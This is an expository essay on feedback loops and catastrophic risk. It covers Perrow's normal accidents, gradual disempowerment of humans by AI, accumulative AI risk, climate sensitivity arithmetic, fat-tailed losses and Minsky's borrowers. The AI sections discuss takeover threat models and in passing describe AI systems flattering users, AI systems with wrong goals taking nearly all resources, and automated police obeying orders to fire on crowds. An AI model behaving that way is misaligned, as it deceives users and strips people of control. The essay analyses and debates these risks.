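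This is a good reply to Perrow's claim about management, but it applies to a limited range of organisations. A carrier crew can practise thousands of landings and learn from small mistakes. The first users of a new technology have no such experience, and few companies can spend as freely on safety as a navy. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, so their work shows that high reliability is possible but not how common it is.

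Critics also say that Perrow's theory is hard to test. There is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so an analyst who already knows that a plant had an accident can usually find plenty of both. If a similar plant runs safely for 40 years, a supporter can say that its accident has not happened yet. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that even Three Mile Island was a poor example. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, where operators made a similar mistake, but the lesson never reached the crew in Pennsylvania. On this reading, the accident came from bad management and was avoidable. Perrow himself blamed ordinary management failures for the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which reduces the number of disasters his theory explains.

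### Threats that weaken the defences against them

A feedback loop is more dangerous when it disables the people who would respond. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, call this a "disempowerment spiral": a threat reduces someone's capacity to respond to it, so the threat grows and reduces that capacity further. HIV, for example, attacks the immune system that would otherwise fight it. Organised criminals can take over a city in the same way, by bribing police officers and frightening witnesses. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, operators lost control of a reactor, but engineers, regulators and emergency services outside the plant could all still do their jobs.

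Suppose a gang grows by 10 per cent a month and the police can arrest 12 members a month. The police can keep any gang of fewer than 120 members from growing. Now suppose that intimidation reduces arrests by one a month for every 10 members. The limit drops to 60, because a gang of 60 gains six members a month and loses six. At 50 members the gang gains five and loses seven, so it shrinks. At 70 it gains seven and loses five, so it grows, and the police make fewer arrests each month.

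At the tipping point in this example, the police are still making half as many arrests as they could at the start. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt say that real spirals also usually become impossible to stop well before the victim is powerless. They conclude that studies of existential risk should pay less attention to how humanity might finally die and more to the period when people could still prevent it.

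A threat can weaken people's ability to understand a problem, act on it, or cooperate. Depression, for example, can lead someone to misjudge what help is available, while political polarisation can stop people from working together on a problem they all recognise. The damage usually weakens responses to other threats too. People with advanced HIV often die of infections that a healthy immune system would have controlled, and a society that has lost trust in its institutions may handle the next emergency badly.

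The idea explains why people might not stop a danger once it became bad enough. But examples like HIV do not show how common such spirals are. Most infections never disable the immune system, and most criminal gangs never take over a city. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt admit that they have no tight argument that most existential risks would take this form. They find it likely because humanity has a fair amount of control over its surroundings today, and it is easier to imagine people losing that control in stages than all at once.

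### Gradual disempowerment by AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, without assuming that any AI system tries to seize power. It argues that large institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot work without people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers. Cultures need people to pass them on, so a culture that killed off its followers would disappear. Even a selfish ruler therefore has some reason to keep people alive, educated and fairly content.

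Companies and governments depend on people, and AI could remove this dependence. If AI can do a job better and more cheaply than a person, a company that keeps people in the job will lose business to one that does not. Each replacement may make sense to the manager, but together they reduce people's income and their say in decisions. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, and automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. AI systems would also produce more of what people read and watch, and an idea that harms people could spread further if the economy no longer needed those people.

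If people lost influence in one part of society, they would lose it faster elsewhere. Companies that had replaced their workers could lobby for laws that favoured automation, and AI-produced media could persuade people that the change was normal. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could leave people with no real influence over society and no way to regain it. If AI also sped up AI research, people would have less time to respond.

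How far this process goes depends on how strongly the economy, government and culture are linked. Suppose that each point of influence people lose in one of the three costs them 0.3 points in each of the other two. Each round of losses is then 0.6 times as large as the one before, so an initial loss of 10 points grows to a total of 25 and stops there. If the links have a strength of 0.4, the total is 50. At 0.5, each round is as large as the last, and the losses continue until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured these links, so the argument gives a reason to expect some amplification but not a runaway.

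Tom Davidson, who researches the effects of advanced AI, thinks the economic part of the argument fails. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people would still own companies and other assets after losing their wages, so the profits from AI would go to human owners. Governments could also tax AI systems' income. As long as people had the money, they would decide which books, films and ideas sold well. Davidson accepts that a small group might end up with nearly all the power, but he sees little reason for that group to lose it too. If AI systems did what their users wanted, the few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies could ask them for honest advice on where events were heading. He guesses that, with such systems available, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with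 the wrong goals.

Kulveit replies in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that critics often argue one part of society is safe by assuming that another will protect it. For example, owning shares is useful only if a government enforces property rights, and that government may also have stopped needing people. This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on ordinary shareholders or voters, but a weaker one to Davidson's point about the people at the top, who would control the AI systems directly.

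Davidson also built the strongest version of the argument he could. In that version, customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, so companies stop selling honest ones. Rival countries cannot check one another's promises, so none of them slows down. Leaders adopt beliefs that justify what competition already rewards, and AI systems with the wrong goals take nearly all of the world's resources without planning a takeover. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought it was unlikely.

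The economist Tyler Cowen objected on different grounds in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He doubted that humans had ever been in control of society. He also argued that a united society could always overpower a lone individual but hardly ever does, because people rarely unite to do so. He thought American and Chinese AI systems would be just as unlikely to unite against humans, so he expected "checks and balances forever". But gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems to unite. Two rival companies can both replace their workers, and their rivalry gives them a reason to do it sooner.

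Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe many loops that speed up disempowerment but leave out those that would slow it down, such as organised resistance. This may be the most important criticism for a theory of feedback. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for limits on AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ so much, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

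Resistance may work only for a while, however, because strikes depend on employers needing their workers, and AI could remove that need. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, though he expects skilled professionals to organise better than the textile workers did. If the loss of bargaining power is the main danger, people would have to win legal protection while employers and governments still depended on them.

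Even a large transfer of decisions to AI would not necessarily be a disaster. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions away from AI systems that were wiser than people and shared their aims. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that deferring to an assistant is not harmful in itself but becomes harmful if it gives people a false picture of reality or leads them to act against their own values. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation becomes an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lose any realistic way of taking the decisions back.

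Matthew Barnett went further in a comment on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, suggesting that peaceful disempowerment might be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it with the aristocracy's loss of influence during the Industrial Revolution, which few people now regret. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because aristocrats lost power to other human beings, who needed the same food, air and legal protection as they did. People who lost power to AI systems could not rely on those systems sharing such needs.

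### Failures that spread between systems

A catastrophe could also come from many smaller failures with no common cause. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, lesser harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses slowly reduce a society's ability to cope with shocks, until one more event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. People usually discuss these harms as social problems rather than as threats to humanity's survival.

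A power grid shows how this could happen. Suppose ten identical power stations share the demand for electricity, and each runs at 85 per cent of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine have to run at about 94 per cent, which they can do. Then suppose demand rises over several years until each station runs at 92 per cent. Nothing seems wrong, but the grid no longer has enough spare capacity to cover the loss of a station. If one fails, the other nine need to run at 102 per cent. One overloads, the remaining eight face 115 per cent, and the whole grid goes down unless someone cuts off customers in time.

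*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks the argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, those harms will be much worse in combination than separately, and the combined harm will be large enough for an existential catastrophe. The first claim is the easiest to support. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and AI could make such attacks more common. The second is also reasonable, since a similar attack during an epidemic would hit hospitals that had no spare beds. The third needs much more evidence, because societies have survived many combined crises.

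Research on systemic risk gives some reasons to expect failures to spread further than they once did. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier work that identified three long-term trends: human activity has grown in scale, and its parts have become more connected and less diverse. Diversity matters because one flaw can disable every system that shares it. Arnscheidt and colleagues also stress that a catastrophe depends on a society's vulnerability as well as the original hazard. A volcanic eruption that ruined harvests would be far more dangerous to countries that had no food reserves or had stopped trading with one another.

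Connections can reduce risk as well as spread it. Trade can carry a financial crisis from one country to another, but it can also bring food to a country whose harvest has failed. More connections tend to protect people against local shocks but expose them to global ones. The overall effect depends on which kind of shock occurs and whether anyone can cut a harmful connection without losing the useful ones.

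A global catastrophe could fall well short of an existential one. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the death of 10 per cent of the population as a rough threshold for a global catastrophe, which would leave more than seven billion people alive. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from the first failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence. People live in very different places and conditions, so anyone who claims that a catastrophe would cause extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail in all of them. To show that a collapse would be permanent, they would have to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

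### Plausible or expected?

Most of these writers claim that catastrophe is plausible, not that it is the default outcome. Bales says this openly and compares his analysis to NASA studying how a space mission might fail. He deliberately leaves out ways AI might prevent harm, such as improving defences against cyberattacks. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it can't show how likely they are. Kasirzadeh likewise calls accumulative catastrophe a serious possibility. Kulveit and colleagues write that the process they describe could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, and call for research and policies to prevent it.

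Perrow did think serious accidents were inevitable in some industries, but an inevitable accident at a power plant is not an inevitable global catastrophe.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the "baseline scenario" if AI becomes far more capable than people and nothing worse happens first. He expects it even if developers learn to make AI systems do what their users want, because people would keep handing over power voluntarily. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic, but they expect a superintelligent AI to kill everyone directly.

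Mowshowitz's conclusion requires not only reinforcing loops but also that competition defeat every serious attempt to keep people in charge, including laws that applied to all the competitors at once. If such laws were enforceable, a company could keep people in important jobs without losing business to a rival that had replaced them. Without enforcement, each company and country would have a reason to hand over more power even when its leaders could foresee the result.

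## The case that unknown loop strengths leave the outcome open

The predictions that societies will correct themselves and that risks will compound both depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how quickly regulators will respond to a new harm or how far a loss of influence at work carries over into politics. A third view is that small differences in these quantities can change the outcome completely, so there are no good grounds for confidence in either prediction. The best mathematical support for this view comes from climate science, where researchers have spent decades trying to measure the combined strength of a set of feedback loops.

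### Small errors in a loop, large errors in the outcome

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled and stayed doubled. In 1979 a panel of American scientists put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. By 2007 computers and observations had improved greatly, but the range had barely narrowed. Roe and Baker argued that the main obstacle to narrowing it was the arithmetic of feedback rather than any particular gap in the science.

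Doubled carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2°C of warming without feedback, so with feedback it causes 1.2/(1 − *f*). Suppose the true feedback factor is slightly higher than the estimate, by an amount *e*. The gain is then 1/(1 − *f* − *e*) instead of 1/(1 − *f*), and the difference between the two is

*e*/[(1 − *f*)(1 − *f* − *e*)]

A small error *e* in *f* changes the gain *G* by about *e*/(1 − *f*)², which equals *G*²*e*. At a gain of 3, the error in the gain is therefore about nine times the error in *f*.

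The uncertainty in *f* comes mostly from clouds. In one set of climate models that Roe and Baker used, water vapour and related effects contributed 0.31 to *f*, clouds 0.22, and the melting of reflective ice and snow 0.09. The standard deviations, which measure how widely the models disagreed, were 0.04, 0.12 and 0.02. The squares of independent uncertainties add, so the total standard deviation was √(0.04² + 0.12² + 0.02²), or about 0.13. Water vapour was the largest feedback, but clouds accounted for almost nine tenths of the sum under the square root.

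Roe and Baker took 0.65 as a typical value of *f*, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If the errors follow a bell curve, *f* has a 95 per cent chance of lying within 1.96 standard deviations of the estimate, or between about 0.40 and 0.90. The table shows the warming this range implies, and the warming the same uncertainty would imply if the loops were weaker or balancing.

| Estimate of *f* | Warming at that estimate | 95 per cent range | Width of the range |
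|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3.4°C | 2.0 to 12.6°C | 10.6°C |
| 0.1 | 1.3°C | 1.0 to 1.9°C | 0.8°C |
| −0.65 | 0.7°C | 0.6 to 0.9°C | 0.2°C |

Uncertainty about *f* makes the outcome very hard to predict when the loops are strongly reinforcing, but matters little when they are balancing. The range of warming in the top row is also lopsided, running from 1.4°C below the central estimate if *f* is at the low end to 9.2°C above it if *f* is at the high end.

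Someone who thinks a society's balancing loops are stronger than its reinforcing ones can therefore misjudge their strengths badly and still be right about the outcome, as long as the balancing loops act quickly. (A strong balancing loop with a long delay can cause growing swings, as the thermostat with old readings did.) Someone who thinks the reinforcing loops are strong but will stop just short of a runaway has much less room for error.

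### The dispute over Roe and Baker's argument

Roe and Baker also claimed that learning more about the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of possible warming. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) rejected this in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?* They agreed that feedback magnifies uncertainty, but pointed out that this makes better knowledge of *f* more useful, because feedback also magnifies any reduction in the error.

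The two sides disagreed because they measured uncertainty differently. Roe and Baker had looked at the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8°C, just above the usual range. The table applies their formula to an *f* of 0.65 with different standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of *f* | 95 per cent range | Chance of 4.5 to 8°C | Chance of more than 8°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.9 to 21.4°C | 20% | 9% |
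| 0.13 | 2.0 to 12.6°C | 20% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 2.2 to 7.8°C | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 2.7 to 4.8°C | 5% | less than 0.01% |

As the standard deviation of *f* falls from 0.15 to 0.10, the whole range shrinks by more than two thirds, but the chance of 4.5 to 8°C of warming hardly changes, because probability moves into that interval from higher temperatures almost as fast as it moves out towards lower ones. Hannart and colleagues were right that better knowledge of *f* narrows the range, but this would do little to reassure a government worried about 5 or 6°C of warming until the uncertainty had fallen a long way.

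Other critics attacked the formula itself. It treats *f* as constant however much the planet warms. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, objected that this simplification fails exactly where the formula gives its most alarming results. When *f* is close to 1, the main effects almost cancel, and a small effect that the formula leaves out can decide the outcome. They added a term for feedback that changes with temperature:

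(1 − *f*)*T*/0.3 + *aT*² = 4

Here *T* is the warming, 4 is roughly the extra energy, in watts per square metre, trapped when carbon dioxide doubles, and 0.3 is the warming each watt would cause without feedback. If *a* is zero, this is the original formula, which has no solution at *f* = 1. If *a* is 0.1, the warming at *f* = 1 is √(4/0.1), or about 6.3°C.

The size of *a* therefore matters. In *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, Roe and Baker (2011) collected 12 estimates from published climate models and found that *a* lay between about −0.06 and 0.06. Four of the estimates were negative, and a negative value makes extreme warming more likely. In *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, Roe and Armour (2011) calculated that *a* would have to be about 1.2 to make the range symmetrical, but that 0.11 would be enough to eliminate warming above 8°C.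 The lopsided shape looks secure, since 1.2 is about 20 times the largest estimate, but the possibility of warming above 8°C is much less secure, since 0.11 is less than twice that estimate.

Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) argued in *Reply to Roe and Baker’s comment on “Another look at climate sensitivity”* that the lopsided range still depended on assuming a broad and symmetrical spread of errors in *f*, and that a formula can match the results of climate models without explaining them. They thought the real danger lay near tipping points. In their simple model, the Earth has two stable climates, today's and a frozen one, and a small push has a large effect only when the planet is close to the threshold between them. Roe and Baker saw little evidence that such a global threshold was a practical concern over the range of warming that people can reasonably expect. In a blog post also called *another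 look at climate sensitivity* (2010), the climate scientist James Annan called the point about *a* elegant but wasn't sure how much it mattered.

Annan had a different complaint. Before looking at any evidence, many researchers treated every temperature within some wide range as equally likely. Curry (2011), in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, reproduced the abstract of a paper in which Annan and Julia Hargreaves called the results of this choice unacceptable. Although the choice sounds neutral, it gives extra weight to high warming. In the formula, warming of 2.4 to 3°C corresponds to an *f* of 0.5 to 0.6, and warming of 6 to 12°C to an *f* of 0.8 to 0.9. Treating every value of *f* as equally likely gives these two outcomes the same weight, whereas treating every temperature as equally likely gives the hotter one ten times as much.

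Roe and Baker's formula is equivalent to starting with every value of *f* equally likely, so Annan's criticism applies less to them than to the studies that started with every temperature equally likely. The criticism would also apply to estimates of social dangers, because a forecaster who claims to know nothing about a loop still has to choose which quantity's values to treat as equally likely, and that choice can produce most of the alarming result.

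Roe and Armour defended the lopsided range with a calculation that starts from observations instead of *f*. It divides the warming observed so far by the energy that caused it, then scales the result up to doubled carbon dioxide. The warming was well known, at about 0.76°C, but the energy was less certain because sulphates and other reflective particles offset an unknown share of the effect of greenhouse gases. The best estimate of the energy was 0.90 watts per square metre, with a standard deviation of 0.55. That estimate gives a sensitivity of about 3.1°C. One standard deviation more energy lowers the sensitivity to 1.9°C, while one standard deviation less raises it to 8.0°C. The range is lopsided because the calculation divides by a small, uncertain number, as 1/(1 − *f*) does.

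### How climate scientists narrowed the range

Roe and Baker correctly predicted in 2007 that the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, would give much the same range as the last one. In 2013 the IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, the same as the 1979 estimate.

When the 2007 paper appeared, however, there was already a way to narrow the uncertainty. Climate scientists on the blog RealClimate warned readers not to conclude that climate sensitivity was unknowable, and pointed to work by Annan and Hargreaves that had combined twentieth-century observations with evidence from the last ice age. Together, the two sources put the sensitivity near 3°C and very probably below 4.5°C, a much tighter estimate than either gave alone.

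Combining evidence works only if researchers can judge how independent it is. Suppose three kinds of evidence each multiply the odds of 3°C over 6°C by four. Together they multiply the odds by 64 if they are independent, but if all three share the same mistaken assumption, they may shift the odds little more than one would alone.

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough attempt to estimate climate sensitivity in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. They combined studies of physical processes such as cloud formation, the record of warming since the nineteenth century, and evidence about ancient climates. They found a 66 per cent chance that the sensitivity was between 2.6 and 3.9°C, and a 90 per cent chance that it was between 2.3 and 4.7°C. All three kinds of evidence were hard to reconcile with a value below 2°C, and the cooling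 of the last ice age was the strongest evidence against a value above 4.5°C. When they varied their assumptions, the 90 per cent range stayed between 2.0 and 5.7°C.

Annan was one of the 25 authors, and the result corrected both his earlier guess and the high estimates he had attacked. The Skeptical Science writer dana1981 (2013) had quoted Annan as saying that a value slightly under 2°C looked "a whole lot more plausible than anything above 4.5".

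The IPCC adopted a similar range in 2021. In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of its report, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as in 2013, and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Armour and Jean-Louis Dufresne, who had taken opposite sides in the argument about Roe and Baker, were both lead authors. The chapter still could not rule out values above 5°C.

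Between 2013 and 2021, scientists narrowed the likely range mostly by ruling out weak feedback. When these temperatures are converted back into feedback factors, the lower end rose from an *f* of 0.20 to 0.52, while the upper end fell only from 0.73 to 0.70. This fits Roe and Baker's warning that high values are the hardest to exclude, though they had been too pessimistic about narrowing the range as a whole.

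More recent work has lowered the upper end of the range for climate sensitivity. During the last ice age, huge ice sheets changed where the oceans cooled, which changed the clouds in ways that strengthened the feedbacks. Ice sheets, mountains and vegetation had a similar influence in the Pliocene, a warm period about three to five million years ago. Researchers who assume that those feedbacks apply unchanged today will overestimate the modern sensitivity. *Paleoclimate Pattern Effects in the Pliocene and Last Glacial Maximum* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the difference and finds a central estimate of 2.8°C, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 4.0°C. *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st century warming* (2026) explains that new reconstructions make the Pliocene about 1°C warmer than scientists had thought. Without the correction, that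 extra warmth would point to a higher sensitivity.

Some disagreement about climate sensitivity remains. Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, questioned whether the uncertainty had been reduced since 2020 and criticised a reanalysis by the independent researcher Nicholas Lewis that had produced lower values. Lewis replied in a published comment (2025) and in a blog post, *Addressing misconceptions about climate sensitivity research* (2025). In the blog post, he accused them of misrepresenting the reanalysis and repeated its claim that the 2020 assessment contained methodological errors. By contrast, Carbon Pulse's *Earth’s GHG sensitivity likely higher than thought, worsening climate risks, warns report* (2026) covered a report that concluded sensitivity is probably higher than previously thought.

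Climate scientists could narrow the range because they had several fairly independent ways to measure the same quantity. Someone estimating how strongly a society will amplify or dampen the dangers of advanced AI has far less evidence. Historians can compare earlier technologies, and social scientists can measure single links in a loop, but nobody can examine an earlier civilisation that went through the same change.

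### Extreme warming takes a long time

The highest climate sensitivities are less frightening because, as Marcia Baker and Gerard Roe pointed out in *The Shape of Things to Come* (2009), very large warming would take very long to arrive. Roe and Armour noted that the full response might take thousands of years, so they thought arguments about the exact shape of the range of sensitivities were less important than the damage climate change could do this century.

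In Roe's simple model, a system with a higher gain takes proportionally longer to settle. Without feedback, two hypothetical planets would each complete about two thirds of their warming in 10 years. With feedback, one has a gain of 2.5 and will eventually warm by 3°C, and the other has a gain of 10 and will eventually warm by 12°C. After 10 years, the first has warmed by 1.0°C and the second by 1.1°C. After 50 years, they have warmed by 2.6°C and 4.7°C. The second planet gets close to 12°C only after about 500 years.

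This delay gives people on the more sensitive planet time to act, but it also makes the danger hard to detect. The two planets look almost the same for the first decade, so a slow start is weak evidence that a loop is harmless.

A high gain doesn't guarantee that people will have much time, because recovery time also depends on how long each pass round the loop takes. Heat takes centuries to reach the deep ocean, but frightened depositors can empty a bank in a day. If *f* is above 1, the change doesn't slow down until something else stops it.

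### When the rarest disasters matter most

In a distribution with a fat tail, extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve. They can account for most of the expected loss, which is calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the chance of losing £1 is 1 in 2, the chance of losing £2 is 1 in 4, the chance of losing £4 is 1 in 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 50p to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probabilities instead started at 3 in 4 and were divided by four each time the loss doubled, the expected loss would be only £1.50.

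In Roe and Baker's formula, each doubling of warming beyond about 100°C roughly halves the chance of exceeding it. The average warming is therefore infinite, even though half of the probability lies below about 3.4°C. The formula stops being a valid description of the Earth well below such temperatures.

The economist Martin Weitzman built a general argument on fat tails in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). People have to estimate the chance of disaster from limited data, so they are unsure how wide the range of outcomes is. This uncertainty fattens the tail, making extreme outcomes more probable. Weitzman combined it with the standard economic assumption that extra income is worth more to people when they are poor. In a common version, halving someone's consumption makes an extra pound worth four times as much to them, so halving it ten times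 makes an extra pound worth about a million times as much.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that when the probability of ruin falls more slowly than the value of an extra pound rises, there is no limit to what people should give up now to secure a little more consumption in the future. He thought this infinite answer revealed a weakness in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and didn't take it as a reason for unlimited spending. The results of such an analysis could depend almost entirely on what economists assumed about disasters too rare for anyone to have observed.

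William Nordhaus, who had criticised Forrester's world model, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of an extra pound has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thought the second condition led to absurd conclusions, because a society that accepted it would give up nearly all its income to avoid a tiny chance of a fatal asteroid impact. People do not behave this way, and it is hard to see why they should.

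Nordhaus also tested extreme assumptions in his own model of the climate and the economy. A catastrophe occurred only when climate sensitivity was very high, damage rose very steeply with temperature, and governments failed to cut emissions as the evidence grew. The last condition depends on whether societies correct themselves. Weitzman's calculation takes the range of outcomes as given, whereas in Nordhaus's model people can foresee damage and act to limit it.

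Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity, but the answer may still depend on the limit an economist sets on the worst possible loss. In the first example above, the expected loss is £5 if the largest possible loss is £512, and £10 if it is about £500,000. In Weitzman's version, the expected loss can grow much faster with the limit, because each extra pound also becomes more valuable. For existential catastrophe, the limit is the value of humanity's whole future. Estimates of that value differ by enormous factors, and people also disagree about the hazard rate.

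### Loops that nobody has included

Roe and Baker knew which loops they were adding, but a model of a society might leave out an important one. Suppose a researcher has found loops with a combined *f* of 0.5, which gives a gain of 2, but has missed another with a strength of 0.3. If the missing loop is reinforcing, the true gain is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. If it is balancing, the true gain is 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25.

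If the two possibilities are equally likely, the average gain is about 3.1, above the researcher's estimate of 2, because the reinforcing loop adds more to the gain than the balancing loop takes away. This gives some reason for caution, but only if the known loops are already reinforcing and the missing one could go either way. If researchers mostly overlook balancing loops, as Jedlička thinks they have with gradual disempowerment, the true gain is probably lower than the modelled gain.

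The strengths of different loops may also be related. Huybers (2010), in *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity*, compared 12 climate models and found that those with stronger cloud feedback tended to have weaker feedback from ice and water vapour. The models gave a 95 per cent range of 2.1 to 5.5°C for climate sensitivity, which widened to 1.9 to 8.0°C when Huybers removed this tendency to offset. A researcher who measured each loop in a society separately, then combined them as if they were unrelated, could also misjudge the range of outcomes. This error would be more dangerous if the loops tended to strengthen together.

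Even the direction of a loop can be hard to establish. Clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat, so climate scientists argued for years about whether changes in clouds would increase or reduce warming. By 2021, Forster and colleagues had concluded with high confidence, based on satellite observations and detailed simulations, that these changes would increase warming overall.

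The direction is harder to determine for a technology that nobody has used on a large scale. Some researchers propose cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This would reduce the harm from warming, but it might also weaken governments' motive to cut emissions, and temperatures would jump if a war or an economic collapse stopped the spraying. A cautious government could not simply avoid the technology, because continued warming is dangerous too.

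Existential risk researchers disagree about how to deal with loops like these. A simple approach is to list the main hazards, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, and estimate the chance of catastrophe from each. A more complex approach, such as Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative catastrophe, starts with how hazards and weaknesses combine.

The simple approach makes it easier to compare dangers and decide where to spend money. The complex one is better at finding chains of events that cross the boundaries between hazards, but it offers little help in choosing among the many possible chains. A list of hazards can still include unknown ones. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers of human origin. The second figure is a personal judgement,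 since nobody can model a danger they haven't thought of.

### Systems that respond to predictions

People, unlike clouds, react to forecasts about them. Suppose that an epidemic would infect 1,000 people if nobody expected it, and that each predicted case makes people cautious enough to prevent 0.6 of a case. If health officials predict 1,000 infections, only 400 people will fall ill and the forecast will be far too high. If they predict 625, caution will prevent 375 and the forecast will be right. The forecast creates a balancing loop with an *f* of −0.6, so the correct prediction is 1,000/(1 + 0.6) = 625.

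A public warning about a bank can create a reinforcing loop. If depositors would have withdrawn £1 million anyway, and each predicted £1 million causes another £0.5 million of withdrawals, the correct forecast is £2 million. If each predicted £1 million caused more than £1 million of withdrawals, the only published forecast that could come true would be that depositors withdraw everything. To make a correct public prediction, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react to it, and their reaction may change once they have seen a few forecasts fail.

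Engineers usually make a machine safe by using reliable parts, separating the parts so that they can be tested alone, and adding spares. In *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that these methods work much less well on systems that adapt, such as economies and ecosystems, because their parts adjust to the attempt to control them. He thought the same was true of large neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI.

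The economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic policy in 1976. A government might notice that unemployment had been low whenever inflation was high, and raise inflation to create jobs. But once workers and companies expected higher prices, they would change the wages they agreed on, and the old relationship could break down. The past data, though accurate, would then be a misleading guide to how people behaved after the policy.

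This is a serious obstacle to measuring social loops, but some responses are stable enough to plan around. For example, people buy less of most things when the price rises, even after they have learned some economics. Steinhardt's argument applies equally to reinforcing and balancing loops. If competing companies notice that they are in a dangerous race, they may agree on rules that weaken the loop, or race harder because each now expects the others to.

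### Deciding before the answer is known

Someone who doesn't know the strength of a loop could reasonably think catastrophe very unlikely or quite likely, depending on their other evidence. An open outcome therefore doesn't imply even odds of safety and disaster. Uncertainty about loop strengths is the strongest objection to people who claim to be sure of the outcome, and it applies equally to optimists and pessimists. The same difficulty arises in AI research, where a modest error in estimating the strength of one loop could change the forecast of whether progress keeps accelerating.

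The physicists Myles Allen and David Frame concluded from Roe and Baker's paper that governments should not commit to a fixed limit on carbon dioxide, since nobody knew exactly how much was dangerous. They thought governments should instead adjust their targets as they learned how the climate was responding. RealClimate agreed that policy should adapt but thought this version relied too much on later corrections, because governments are slow to act on bad news, and by the time they tightened a target the planet might already have passed it. RealClimate preferred to start with a strict limit and revise it as evidence arrived.

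Their disagreement applies to other poorly understood dangers. Waiting for better evidence makes sense if the loop is slow, someone is measuring it, and a late response would still work. If a loop is fast or its damage is permanent, people may have to act before they know how strong it is, and some of their precautions will prove unnecessary.

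## Do calm periods in financial markets breed the next crisis?

Finance offers the best measurements of both stabilising and amplifying loops, because exchanges, banks and governments have recorded prices, debts and failures for two centuries, and there have been hundreds of crises to compare. People disagree about whether the stabilising loops last. A safeguard that makes borrowing look safe may encourage people to borrow until the safeguard is no longer enough.

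### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, Minsky (1992) sorted borrowers by how much of their debt they could pay out of income. A "hedge" borrower can pay the interest and repay the loan. A "speculative" borrower can pay the interest but needs a new loan when the old one falls due. A "Ponzi" borrower can't even pay the interest, and has to borrow more or sell something.

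Suppose a company earns £7 million a year and owes £100 million. At an interest rate of 5 per cent it pays £5 million a year, which leaves too little to repay the loan on time, so it is a speculative borrower. If it has to replace the loan with one at 8 per cent, its interest rises to £8 million, more than it earns, and it becomes a Ponzi borrower even though its business has not changed.

Minsky argued that an economy tends to correct itself when most borrowers are hedge borrowers, but amplifies disturbances when speculative and Ponzi borrowing is heavy. Long prosperity shifts borrowing from hedge to the riskier kinds, even without an outside shock. Loans that seemed bold turn out well, so lenders accept thinner safety margins, and banks compete by inventing new forms of debt.

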